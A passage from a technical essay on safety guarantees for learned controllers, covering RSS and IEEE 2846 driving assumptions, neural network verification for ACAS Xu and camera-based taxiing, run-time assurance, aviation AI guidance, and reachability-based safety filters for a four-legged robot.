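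The main standard on the subject is IEEE 2846, which the engineers' association IEEE (2022) published in April 2022. For each scenario, it lists the assumptions about other road users that every safety model for automated driving has to consider. It doesn't set values for these assumptions or require RSS or any other particular model. The table gives some of the assumptions from the slides in which IEEE (2022) presented the standard shortly before publication.

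| Scenario | What the model has to assume about the other road user |
|---|---|
| Driving behind someone | Hardest braking |
| Driving with someone behind as well as in front | For the one behind: highest acceleration, weakest braking, longest response time |
| Driving next to someone | Highest sideways speed and acceleration, longest response time |
| A pedestrian or cyclist crosses the road | Highest speed, fastest change of direction, longest response time |
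| Crossing an intersection in full view | Hardest and weakest braking, fastest change of direction, longest response time |

Each entry on the list gives a bound as a symbol, without a number. The entry for driving behind another road user is $\beta^{lon}(t) \le \beta^{lon}_{max}$, which means that the other road user never brakes harder than some maximum. The maker has to choose a "reasonably foreseeable" maximum, which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", but the definition sets no minimum rate. Two makers can therefore both consider this assumption and get different gaps in the example above, 61.5 m if they assume braking of up to 10 m/s² and 41.5 m if they assume up to 5 m/s².

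The slides mention only two figures of this kind that were already in regulations. German rules allow an automated car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A UN regulation on automated lane keeping counts the car's own braking as an emergency manoeuvre if it exceeds 5 m/s². Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, part of the documentation for a free software version of RSS, calls its own values "only suggestions and open for discussion".

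Factory standards use a single walking speed of 1.6 m/s, but the pedestrian speeds that the IEEE slides list from the research literature vary widely. The maximum is 1.8 m/s for people walking in a laboratory, 4.6 m/s for jaywalkers in one study, and 12.4 m/s, a champion sprinter's pace, for runners in others. In two seconds, a person covers 3.2 m at 1.6 m/s and 9.2 m at 4.6 m/s.

Two later documents build on the standard. One is IEEE 3321, a recommended practice published in April (IEEE, 2025), which helps makers choose the missing values. It covers how to pick the scenarios and road users relevant to a given operational design domain, how to set the bounds and update them as a situation develops, and how to validate the chosen values by examining how the safety model behaves with them. For example, a maker might assume a higher top speed for a pedestrian who starts running. The practice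 allows for different performance targets, so two makers can validate different values by the same method.

The other document is amendment 2846a, which adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user. IEEE (2026) reports that the approved draft went on sale in May 2026. The working group's eight voting members are companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators occasionally attend as observers. This is quite different from the regulation that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had in mind.

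The group states on its web page, IEEE's *VT/ITS/ADS Behavioral Safety*, that compliance with the recommended practice "does not guarantee the safety of the overall system". The scope of IEEE 2846 includes a similar warning and excludes errors of perception and prediction. According to the slides, the standard defines no pass or fail criteria for any scenario. Of the four parts of a guarantee, IEEE 2846 fixes the list of assumptions, at least for its own scenarios, and IEEE 3321 fixes some of the method for gathering evidence, but neither fixes the numbers.

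### What recorded traffic shows

Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, tried to fill in the numbers from real traffic. They used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, showing 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Their software treated each car in turn as the self-driving one, searched for four of the standard's scenarios and recorded the most extreme behaviour of the other road users.

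It found 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, and the hardest braking in any of them was 2.01 m/s². Among 1,464 cases of pedestrians crossing the road, the top speed was 8.24 m/s.

The braking figure would make a poor $b_{\max}$. Ordinary cars can brake about four times as hard, though evidently none had to during those three hours. As with the factory arm's ten measured stops, later cases can exceed the recorded maximum. If later cases are like the recorded ones, a car that follows a few hundred others will, on average, meet about one that brakes harder than that maximum. Longer recordings would raise the maximum, but the maker would still have to decide how rare a braking manoeuvre can be and still count as reasonably foreseeable.

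Other recordings show how often drivers break safe-distance rules. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) scored drivers in Waymo's Open Motion data on how well they kept a safe distance, using 14.3 million data points. Somewhat more than half kept the rule strictly, and very few of the rest broke it badly. Some of the low scores came from errors in the data, such as overlapping detections of vehicles. The study used a traffic rule, not the RSS formula, but its result suggests that a safety proof that assumes all cars comply has little practical relevance. A self-driving car can still keep a safe distance from the car ahead, but it can't control how closely the driver behind follows.

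Behaviour at intersections is worse and varies by site. *SinD 2.0* (2026), a set of drone recordings from Chinese cities, reports that 18% of motor vehicles ran the red light at one site in Chongqing, as did 42% of cyclists and other non-motorised users at a site in Tianjin. These counts seem to include people who crossed the line on yellow, so the true rates of red-light running may be lower. At another Chongqing site, 53% of vehicles crossed a solid line before the junction.

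RSS does allow for some of this. Rule 3 tells the car to yield to a driver who clearly won't stop, and rule 5 requires it to avoid a crash if it can do so safely. But these are best-effort rules, and the proof doesn't cover collisions with people who don't follow the rules themselves.

### Ice, hills and other people's brakes

Even if everyone drives by the rules, the numbers can be wrong for physical reasons. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, set out to check and improve RSS. The critique was friendly, since Intel, Mobileye's parent company, paid for the research and employed Weast.

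Their main point is that $b_{\min}$ depends on the grip between tyre and road at the exact spot where each wheel brakes, and not on the car alone. A weather report or an average over a kilometre of road doesn't reveal that grip. The lead car may brake on a cleared track through the snow while the follower, slightly to one side, is on ice. On a downhill slope gravity works against the brakes, and in a bend the tyres need part of their grip for steering. Hot, wet or worn brakes also lose force.

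The lead car can also slow down faster than expected. Most cars are not designed to brake at more than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), but some owners fit stronger brakes and stickier tyres, and a car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than it could by braking.

The next table applies such surprises to the earlier example. The last column gives the speed at which the follower hits the lead car if it kept the original 56.5 m gap and accelerated throughout its response time.

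| What turns out differently | Gap needed | Impact speed with a gap of 56.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Follower brakes at 3 m/s² (for example, a 10% downhill slope) | 77 m | 11 m/s |
| Follower brakes at 2 m/s² (a slippery road) | 117 m | 16 m/s |
| Lead car brakes at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m | 6 m/s |
| Lead car stops dead | 81.5 m | 14 m/s |
| Follower responds after 1.5 s | 73 m | 12 m/s |

An error of 2 m/s² in the follower's braking deceleration matters far more than the same error in the lead car's. This helps somewhat, because a maker can inspect and test its own cars, although it can't test the roads they will drive on.

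A car can plan for the worst case, but it then has to leave a much longer gap. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 25 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, a follower that can brake at 0.6 to 1 g needs 26.9 m behind a lead car that brakes at 0.6 to 0.7 g. On ice, where the follower can brake at only 0.05 to 0.1 g, it needs 727 m if the lead car may brake at more than 1 g. People would not accept a car that left 727 m on a dry summer day. Sometimes no gap is enough, as in their example of a lead car that slides through an icy valley, up the far side and back down, and collides with the follower at the bottom.

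They suggest dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, called micro-ODDs, such as "flat dry motorway at 54 to 56 mph" or "possible ice on a hill". Each has its own bounds on braking and its own proven distance, and the car switches between them as conditions change. In near-freezing weather, it might switch before it reaches a bridge, even if it has detected no ice. The proof inside each micro-ODD is then sound, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has picked the right one. Behind a car that brakes at 0.7 to 1 g, it keeps 40.5 m if the chosen micro-ODD assumes that its own braking is at least 0.6 g. If its braking is actually between 0.3 and 0.4 g, it needs 100 m.

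Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula itself can miss collisions because it compares only the positions where the two cars come to rest. If the follower has better brakes than the lead car, the two can collide while both are still moving, even though the follower would have stopped behind the lead car. The original proof includes the assumption that the follower brakes less hard than the lead car, which Hasuo calls crucial, but it is easy to overlook.

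A maker who took $b_{\max}$ from the Aachen recordings would have exactly this problem. At the local speed limit of 50 km/h, with the other values as before, the formula gives a minimum gap of zero, and the corrected version by Koopman and colleagues gives 6 m. If the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² when the follower is 6 m behind, the follower hits it about a second later at a closing speed of roughly 10 m/s. With $b_{\max}$ set to 8 m/s², the car would have kept a gap of 34 m.

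In *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, Weast (2020) defends assuming a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake. Without one, a car would always have to keep enough distance to stop behind the best racing car in the world, which human drivers don't do either. Weast regards the chosen values as a society's trade-off between safety and usefulness, and expects them to differ between, say, Germany and Italy. This is a fair reason not to fix one number worldwide, but a weaker reason to let each maker choose its own, since other road users also bear the risk.

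Supporters can also argue that imperfect rules might still be beneficial. *Vision Zero* (2019), by the three originators of RSS, adapts the model to assist human drivers and estimates that it would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. This is Mobileye's own forecast, based on the capabilities of existing sensors, rather than a measured reduction in crashes.

### A car that the sensors miss

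RSS takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given. Fu, Groote and colleagues (2020), in *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving*, object that RSS assumes a system that never malfunctions and perception that detects every road user perfectly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) raises the same perception problem for rule 1, which a car cannot be sure to follow if it fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

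A margin can cover small measurement errors. If the car in the example overestimates the lead car's speed by 2 m/s, for instance, its computed gap is about 5 m too short. But if it fails to detect the lead car at all, there is no measured position to add a margin to, as with the crouching worker beside the factory arm.

The RSS researchers had already addressed malfunctions by distinguishing functional safety, for which cars have their own standard, ISO 26262, from *nominal safety*, which is whether a car in working order makes safe decisions. RSS deals only with nominal safety. Fu and colleagues more or less accept this division. They keep RSS for driving decisions and add monitors, a second network and simpler back-up driving modes, the most basic of which stops the car without using any sensors.

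The first part of Weast's reply on perception is that most sensing errors don't matter. Missing an object 50 m off the road doesn't change what the car should do, so developers should count only the errors that would make it break an RSS rule. Counting those errors gives perception tests a clearer purpose than measuring the miss rate per image.

The other part is redundancy. Weast proposes one sensing system that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, each good enough to drive the car on its own. If each makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and the errors are independent, both fail together about once in 100 million hours. A hundred test cars could check the 10,000-hour figure for each system within months, but no realistic fleet could check the 100-million-hour figure directly.

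The calculation is valid only if the two systems' errors are independent. Heavy rain can blind cameras and weaken lidar at the same time, and an unusual vehicle may confuse both systems. If only 1 in 100 of each system's dangerous errors has a cause that also defeats the other, joint failures occur about once in a million hours, 100 times as often as Weast's figure. A test of 30,000 hours (300 hours for each of 100 cars) would have about a 97% chance of ending without any such failure.

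## Neural networks in aircraft: collision avoidance and taxiing

The rules for the robot at the wall, the factory arm and the following car work without anyone looking inside the learned component. Aircraft researchers have also tried to prove properties of the neural network itself. This works well for a network that takes in a handful of numbers, but is much harder for one that takes in camera images, because the proof has to cover every image the camera might deliver.

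### Five numbers in, one advisory out

Large airliners must carry a system that detects an impending collision and tells the pilot how to avoid it. A newer family of such systems, ACAS X, includes ACAS Xu for unmanned aircraft, which gives turn instructions. Its developers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the table takes up more than 2 GB, a worrying amount for certified aircraft computers. An early prototype replaced it with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB.

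Each network has 300 nodes in six layers and takes five numbers as input. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), a weak left or right turn (1.5° per second), and a strong left or right turn (3° per second). The aircraft follows the advisory with the lowest score. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft are at the same height determine which of the 45 networks runs.

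*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that a wrong advisory could send the aircraft towards the intruder, which could be worse than no advisory. Developers had tested the earlier system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network accepts any combination of distances, angles and speeds, and it could give a wrong advisory for a combination that lies between two that the simulations covered.

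Katz and colleagues therefore set out to prove properties that hold for every input in a given region. One of their ten properties concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 ft |
| $\theta$ | Direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (within 3.4° of straight ahead) |
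| $\psi$ | Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | At least 3.10 radians (within 2.4° of head-on) |
| $v_{own}$ | Aircraft's own speed | At least 980 ft/s |
| $v_{int}$ | Intruder's speed | At least 960 ft/s |

The property is that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score for inputs in these ranges. The check covered 42 of the 45 networks, leaving out the three that run when the last advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft are at least a minute from being at the same height.

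### How a solver proves a property

A solver proves this by searching for a counterexample, an input inside the ranges for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If it shows that none exists, the property holds.

Each node in these networks adds up weighted values from the layer before and applies the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the sign of every node's sum is known, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, which standard methods solve quickly. But 300 nodes have $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$, combinations of signs, far too many to try one by one.

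A toy network shows how solvers avoid most of them. It has one input $x$ between −1 and 1, two nodes, and the output

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

Suppose the property is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5. Each node's value lies between 0 and 1, so a quick estimate gives $y \le 2$, which is too loose to prove the property. The solver then splits the problem on the sign of $x$, which settles the behaviour of both nodes at once. If $x \ge 0$, the second node is zero and $y = x \le 1$. If $x \le 0$, the first node is zero and $y = -x \le 1$. The property holds in both cases.

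Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, delays splitting as long as possible. It starts with values that may contradict some of the nodes and repairs the contradictions one at a time. It splits on a node only after repairing it five times. After splits on about 10% of the nodes, the bounds were often enough to resolve all the others without splitting.

Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 networks in just under eight hours. Another property took four and a half days to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four more. For a third property, it found an input on which a network contradicted the original table, and the developers planned to retrain that network.

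A counterexample can also mean that the property was a poor choice, which people have to judge because the solver only determines whether the property holds. For example, 35 networks violated the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advisory.

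### What the tools can handle now

Progress since 2017 has been fast. An annual competition tests neural network verification tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 sets. The ACAS Xu set has 186 pairs of a network and a property, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. Three tools solved all of them, proving the property in 139 cases and finding counterexamples in the other 47. An AI coding tool wrote one of the three, Vibecheck, over two months under human direction.

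The next table shows how the overall winner, α,β-CROWN, did on some of the other problems.

| Network | Parameters | What the tool had to settle | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ten safety properties | 186 of 186 |
| Large image classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | Whether changing some or all pixels slightly can change the label | 18 of 18 |
| Medium image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The same, for all pixels | 160 of 200 |
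| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | The same, for all pixels | 123 of 200 |

A network's size alone is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the problems for the largest network involve changing only one pixel, while transformers contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. For the image classifiers, each proof also covers only inputs close to one particular image.

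Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample, including the winner, which gave one. Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200 transformer problems. That may be right, but it's hard to check because the problem set leaves out cases with known counterexamples and so would rarely expose a false proof. The organisers want tools to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, which would remove the need to trust the tool.

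For standardisation, the competition's file formats matter more than the scores. Every network comes in the ONNX format and every property in VNN-LIB, whose 2026 version has a formal grammar. Claims about collision avoidance, power grids and image recognition therefore already share a form, but the ranges in the head-on property apply only to ACAS Xu.

### From the network to the flight

Proving a property of the network doesn't prove that the flight is safe, as the head-on property shows. At 980 and 960 ft/s, the aircraft close 1,940 ft every second, so from 1,800 ft apart they meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the aircraft only about 22 ft sideways in that time. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, count two aircraft at the same height as having a near mid-air collision if they come within 500 ft of each other. If the two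 aircraft here are at the same height, they will have a near mid-air collision whichever advisory the network gives. It is reassuring that the network doesn't recommend carrying on, but proving this doesn't ensure that the aircraft stay apart.

To prove that aircraft stay apart, one has to follow the whole loop, in which the network gives an advisory, the aircraft turns, and a second later the network runs again on the new situation. Bak and Tran did this backwards from the collision:

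1. They divided all near-collision states into small cells, by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the two aircraft must have been one second earlier, for each possible turn.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the ones in which the networks really would have commanded that turn.
4. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier states remained or they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system is not yet active.

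If every trail ends before reaching the starting distance, no encounter can end in a near-collision, but if any trail reaches that distance, the system has failed to prevent a near-collision.

The third step cannot try every state in a cell, because there are infinitely many. Bak and Tran therefore rounded each state to the nearest point on a grid before passing it to the network, which left a finite number of inputs to try. The method works for any network with few inputs, however large the network is. But the proof only covers a system that rounds, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the same rounding into the aircraft.

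The system failed even though the analysis assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. After refining the grid, the researchers found encounters in which the original networks, without any rounding, also led to collisions. The rounded version was safe only under tighter assumptions about the aircraft's own speed.

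The collisions are stronger evidence than the safety proof. They occurred with perfect sensors and a predictable intruder, so neither sensor error nor erratic flying by the intruder can explain them, although they involved networks from an early prototype and not the table itself. The proof checks for collisions only once a second. At the top speeds the system allows, two aircraft flying head-on cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in 0.42 seconds, so they could pass through it between two checks. The researchers note that established methods could fix this.

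*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) reports better results for other networks. It used solvers such as Reluplex to bound the networks' advisories and then computed every way an encounter could unfold. Networks inspired by ACAS X, some advising turns and others climbs and descents, were provably safe as long as the aircraft's motion stayed within set bounds. With looser bounds, unsafe encounters became possible. The guarantee again depends on a disturbance bound, and someone has to show that real pilots and aircraft stay within it.

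*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) follows the same pattern as the robot at the wall. A theorem prover first establishes which advisories are safe in which states, for an encounter of any length. A solver then only has to check that the network always picks a safe advisory for the current state, without simulating the flight. Checking the control loop step by step instead tends to cover only a limited time, and the approximation errors grow over that time.

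*Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) gives a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for a network that advises climbs and descents. The result depends on an assumed probability distribution over the aircraft's movements instead of an assumed bound on them, and either assumption may be wrong.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

Solvers typically treat the network as a formula over real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. In the common 32-bit format, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on two computers that add the terms in different orders.

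Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a proof about a neural network. They tested image classifiers with a solver said to settle every case. From each of two collections, they took 32 images for which the solver had proved that no small change to the pixels could alter the label. They darkened each image until the proof only just succeeded, then changed the pixels at random by less than a millionth of their range. They repeated this with five common ways of carrying out the network's arithmetic, and in 82 of the 320 cases they found an image that the proof had ruled out. All five methods were affected, the worst being one that trades accuracy for speed.

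Jia and Rinard had to search deliberately for these images, at the edge of what the solver could prove. An aircraft would seldom encounter such a case by chance, and a switch between two advisories with almost the same score may not matter much. It would matter more if someone could choose the inputs, or if several properties held only narrowly.

One remedy is to prove slightly more than necessary, for example that another advisory beats "clear of conflict" by some margin. Jia and Rinard warn that a margin picked by feel guarantees nothing. It has to exceed the worst rounding error of both the solver and the computer that runs the network, which depends on how each does its arithmetic. Another option is to restrict the network to numbers coarse enough to be computed without rounding errors. Either way, the guarantee then also depends on an assumption about the aircraft's software. Reluplex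 measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when necessary, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that this made the results certain.

The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier editions had accepted counterexamples that fell slightly outside the stated ranges, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The input must now satisfy the ranges exactly, and the organisers run the network with one fixed version of the software. This makes the results repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on the software.

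### A network that steers by camera

The head-on property can be written in five lines because each input to ACAS Xu has a meaning. TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft, instead takes images of the ground ahead from a camera on the wing, and the individual pixels have no such meaning. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple controller steers in proportion to these two errors.

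Ideally, one would prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway for every image the camera could take there, but nobody has a formula that separates those images from noise. Researchers shrank each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels, but with 256 shades per pixel, that still leaves about $10^{308}$ possible images. Nearly all of them are noise that no camera will ever record. The rest show a taxiway in sunshine, rain or dusk, with skid marks, shadows and worn paint. A proof for all $10^{308}$ images would fail because the network gives no sensible output for noise. One could prove the property for small changes to a single photograph, but that proof would not cover the same spot an hour later.

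*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) avoids this problem by replacing the camera with a second neural network, called a generator. The researchers trained it on pictures from a flight simulator to draw what the camera would see from a given position and heading. Two extra inputs vary other features of the picture, such as the lighting. The generator and TaxiNet together form a single network with four numerical inputs, so the verification problem is much like the one for ACAS Xu.

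The researchers could then analyse the whole loop. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) divides the possible starting positions and headings into 16,384 cells (128 × 128) and uses standard tools to verify the system. For each cell, the tools bound the steering command over every position in the cell and every picture the generator can produce from there. These bounds show where the aircraft can go next.

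The 2026 competition included a related set of 60 problems on this combined network. Tools had to prove or refute that the steering command stays within a stated margin of a simple linear formula, for values of the two extra inputs between −0.8 and 0.8. Nine tools solved all 60, proving 59 and refuting one, so the taxiing network is now an easy case for the tools.

The proof covers the images the generator can produce. Extending the guarantee to the real aircraft requires assuming that these include, closely enough, everything the camera will see. The generator has only two numbers to represent weather, time of day and the state of the paint. According to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024), the original images were 200 × 360 pixels in colour, and the researchers replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitates it, because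 the tools could not handle the original.

This assumption is at least partly testable. The 2021 study measures how well the generator covers the simulator's pictures, and the 2026 study compares its image model with pictures held out of training. These tests can reveal a bad generator, but they cannot show what the camera on a real aircraft will record, so distribution shift remains a problem. For example, a generator trained on one airport in dry weather does not support a guarantee for another airport in snow.

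More realistic images remain difficult. In a benchmark in which a car must brake for an obstacle, earlier researchers divided the starting states into a 100 × 100 grid and used a generator in the same way, but the 2026 study still describes that benchmark as open.

An easier substitute is a table of measured errors. Engineers collect pictures from known positions, run the network on them and count how often it gives each answer. The table might show, for example, that when the aircraft is left of the centre line, the network places it there in 90% of pictures and wrongly places it on the right in 10%. A program can then treat each estimate as a random draw from the table and compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway, without anyone having to describe an image or analyse the network.

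The added assumption is that errors occur independently and at the measured rates. As with the two detectors watching the factory arm, the same average error rate is far more dangerous if the errors occur in clusters, for example because a hangar's shadow causes the network to make errors every time the aircraft taxies through it. Engineers can count how often errors occur in a row and include that in the table, but they need many more pictures to do so.

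### A trusted controller in reserve

The alternative is to let the network steer and prove something about the equipment around it. Engineers call this *run-time assurance*, and the F-16's automatic pull-up system is an example. The aviation standard on the subject is ASTM F3269, which *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a study of a safety filter on an F-16 test jet, cites. The arrangement has four parts:

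- **The learned controller** does the normal work. Nobody has to trust it.
- **The monitor** checks whether the aircraft is about to leave the states from which the fallback can still keep it safe.
- **The switch** passes on the learned controller's commands until the monitor raises an alarm, and the fallback's commands after that.
- **The fallback** is a simple controller that engineers can verify by conventional means.

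For the taxiing aircraft, this removes the largest part of the proof, which no longer has to describe the set of valid images, bound the network's output or account for its rounding. The remaining claim covers the monitor, the switch and the fallback, and looks much like the claim about the robot at the wall.

Suppose the taxiway extends 10 m to either side of the centre line, and the aircraft is rolling at 10 m/s with a heading 10° off. The monitor and the switch together take up to 0.5 s, and the fallback then brakes at 2 m/s² in a straight line. The aircraft covers

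$$10 \times 0.5 + \frac{10^2}{2 \times 2} = 30 \text{ m}$$

before it stops, and drifts $30 \sin 10° = 5.2$ m sideways. At this speed and heading, the monitor has to act while the aircraft is still at least 5.2 m from the edge. The network can use the 4.8 m nearest the centre line on that side, and the rest is reserve.

The calculation depends on all three trusted parts. On a wet surface where the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the aircraft needs 55 m to stop, drifts 9.6 m and ends up 4.3 m off the taxiway. If the switch takes half a second longer than planned, the drift grows by 0.9 m.

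The monitor needs the most care because it relies on the aircraft's position. If that position comes from TaxiNet, the monitor will be wrong whenever TaxiNet is wrong, and it will fail to act when it should. It needs another source, such as satellite navigation. This source can be much less precise than the camera, which is still needed to follow the centre line. An error of 2 m would be far too large for that task, but the monitor can allow for it by acting 2 m earlier, which leaves the network 2.8 m of room on that side instead of 4.8 m. The aircraft's safety then depends on the position never being off by more than 2 m, even beside a tall building.

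A false alarm that stops an aircraft on a quiet taxiway causes a delay, but one that stops it while crossing an active runway creates a hazard. The maker therefore has to show that the fallback is safe wherever the monitor might trigger it.

A fallback is harder to find in flight because an aircraft cannot stop. Keeping the original table as a fallback for the ACAS Xu networks would take up the 2 GB that the networks were meant to save. A simple rule such as "turn right" would need its own proof for every state in which the switch might occur, and that proof would depend on what the intruder does. Engineers can use reachability analysis to compute the states from which a fallback works, as the next section describes for a four-legged robot.

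Run-time assurance therefore standardises the roles of a system's parts well, because any aircraft, and almost any robot, can have a monitor, a switch and a fallback. The 5.2 m figure, however, applies only to one aircraft at one speed on one surface.

### What aviation guidance covers

Conventional rules for aircraft software call for engineers to trace the code back to written requirements. They cannot do this for a trained network, because no requirement explains why a particular weight has its value.

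Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have had a joint committee on the problem since 2019. Its main document, ARP6983/ED-324, gives guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning. The draft was open for comments until mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European group's list of documents, gives June 2027 as the target for both the main document's supporting information and a report on reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error.

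EUROCAE describes ED-324 as a process standard, so it would mainly specify how a manufacturer develops a network and gathers evidence about it, and would leave open which properties the network must have. One document could probably not do more for two aircraft as different as a collision-avoiding drone and a taxiing airliner.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing its own rules. It started with a 283-page concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 is AI that assists a person, and Level 2 is AI that works in a team with one. The paper's second issue is the basis for the rulemaking, according to the agency's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. In late 2025, EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These are generic, and a second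 proposal, planned for 2026, would carry them over into the regulations for each area of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). The framework also requires makers to define an operational design domain for the learned part. For TaxiNet, this would mean stating the airports, weather and light in which it may steer.

Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* adds that the first proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow. A network that advises a pilot to turn would probably count as Level 1. An aircraft that taxies by camera with nobody in charge goes beyond both levels, even though the proposal covers the supervised learning used to train its network on labelled pictures.

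## One safety filter for many controllers of a four-legged robot

Engineers design an aircraft's monitor and fallback for one vehicle in known surroundings, whereas a four-legged robot may get a newly trained controller every few weeks and walk through unmapped buildings. In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) proposed a safety filter for such a robot that needs no retraining when the controller or the building changes. They tried it with five controllers on a Unitree Go1, a small commercial robot, which makes their study a fairly direct test of whether a guarantee can transfer.

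Many walking robots have two levels of control. A planner picks a walking speed and a turning rate, and a locomotion controller moves the legs to match. The filter sits between the two and changes the speed and turning rate if the robot is about to lose its last chance of avoiding an obstacle. To detect this, it needs the safe set for whatever room the robot is in.

### Reachability as a game

The filter relies on *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, a general method for computing safe sets. The method starts from the *failure set*, the states that count as harm, which here are those where the robot overlaps an obstacle. A function $l(x)$ gives the distance from the robot in state $x$ to the nearest obstacle, and is zero or negative where the two overlap.

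The method then treats the robot's future as a game. The robot chooses its commands $u$ to stay away from obstacles, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance $w$, within a stated bound, to push it into one. No real floor plots against a robot, but if the robot can win against this opponent, it can also cope with any real disturbance within the bound. The *value* of a state is the closest the robot comes to an obstacle when both sides play as well as they can:

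$$V(x) = \max_{u}\,\min_{w}\,\min_{t}\; l(x(t)).$$

For the wheeled robot in front of a wall, the value is $d - v^2/2b$, the distance left over after braking. If the robot is 2 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and can brake at 1 m/s², the value is 1.5 m. If the opponent can weaken the brakes to 0.5 m/s², the value drops to 1 m. The safe set consists of the states with a positive value.

Most robots have no such neat formula, so a computer works backwards from the failure set. It covers the possible states with a grid, sets each value to $l(x)$ and then repeats the update

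$$V(x) \leftarrow \min\big\{\,l(x),\ \max_{u}\min_{w} V(\text{next state})\,\big\}.$$

The first round lowers the value of states from which the opponent can force a collision within one time step, the second round does the same for two steps, and so on until the values stop changing.

The filter passes on the planner's command while $V$ is positive. When $V$ reaches zero, it picks the command closest to the planner's that keeps $V$ from falling further. If the robot starts in the safe set, and the model and the disturbance bound are right, it never hits anything.

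None of this depends on the planner, because $V$ is calculated for the best evasive commands the robot could give, not those its planner would give. Agile But Safe, a rival system from 2024, computes its safety values for one learned controller, so changing that controller means retraining the safety part.

### A walking robot with three variables

The grid limits how detailed the model can be. With 100 grid points per variable, three variables need a million points and twelve need $10^{24}$. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore the legs and describe the robot by its position on the floor, $(p_x, p_y)$, and its heading, $\theta$:

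$$\dot p_x = v\cos\theta + w_x, \qquad \dot p_y = v\sin\theta + w_y, \qquad \dot\theta = \omega + w_\theta.$$

The dots denote rates of change. The commands are the walking speed $v$, from 0 to 2 m/s, and the turning rate $\omega$, up to 2 rad/s (about 115° per second) in either direction. The disturbance $w$ stands for everything the model leaves out.

In this model, the robot stops instantly on command. Without a disturbance, standing still is therefore always safe, and the safe set is the whole floor outside the obstacles. The disturbance bound therefore has to account for the real robot's braking distance as well as for oil on the floor, a kick or a clumsy gait.

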